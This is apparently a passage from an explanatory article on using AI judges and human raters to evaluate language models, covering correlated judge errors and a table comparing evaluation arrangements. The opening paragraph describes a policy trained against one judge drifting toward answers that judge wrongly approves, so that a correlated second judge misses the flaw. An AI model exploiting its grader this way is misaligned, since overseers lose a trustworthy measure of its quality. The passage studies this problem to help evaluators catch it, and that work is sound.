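Kohli's judges were wrong on about 32% of pairs on average. With a correlation of 0.391, the second judge would be wrong on about 59% of the pairs that the first got wrong. Training against the first judge makes this worse because it pushes the policy toward answers that the first judge wrongly approves, where the second judge is least reliable.

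Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges. Kohli's corresponding figures for people on three sentence datasets range from 4.0 to 5.8, so people's errors were correlated too, though apparently less than the models'.

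Models from the same company are likely to make correlated errors because they may share training data and methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when one model checks a weaker model's answers, it overstates the weaker model's accuracy, especially if both come from the same company or family. If both make the same mistake, the model doing the checking marks the wrong answer as correct.

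Choosing judges from different families is therefore sensible, but may not help as much as expected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten openly available judges and found them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The researchers had predicted that errors would be more strongly correlated within model families than across them, but family did not simply explain the pattern. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.19 higher within families, and the panel was still equivalent to only 3.4 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, but judges from different makers also shared many errors.

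A developer can measure this before relying on a second judge, but needs answers of known quality to do so. Some should come from a policy trained against the first judge, because agreement on ordinary answers would not have revealed the problem that Liu and colleagues found.

### What each arrangement changes

A new grader can differ from the old one as an individual, in the population it comes from, in its instructions, or in being a person instead of a model. The arrangements change different combinations of these:

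| Who judges the model | New individuals? | New population? | New instructions? | New kind of judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's held-out labelers | Yes | Same vendors, but unscreened | Probably not | No |
| WebGPT's new contractors | Yes | Not clear | Yes | No |
| CriticGPT's contractors | Not necessarily, but nobody rated their own critiques | No | Largely the same | No |
| Arena voters, for a model that did not learn from the arena | Yes | Yes | Yes, voters get none | No |
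| Arena voters, for a model trained on arena votes | Mostly | No | No | No |
| A second AI judge, for a policy trained by AI | Yes | Less than it appears, if their errors are correlated | Depends on the prompt | No |
| People, for a policy trained by AI | Yes | Yes | Depends on the task | Yes |

A model that wins with its training labelers but loses on the arena may have learned those labelers' quirks, or arena voters may want something the developer's instructions discouraged. A test that changes several things at once may still be more useful for deciding whether to release a model to the public, because its users will also differ from its training labelers in several ways.
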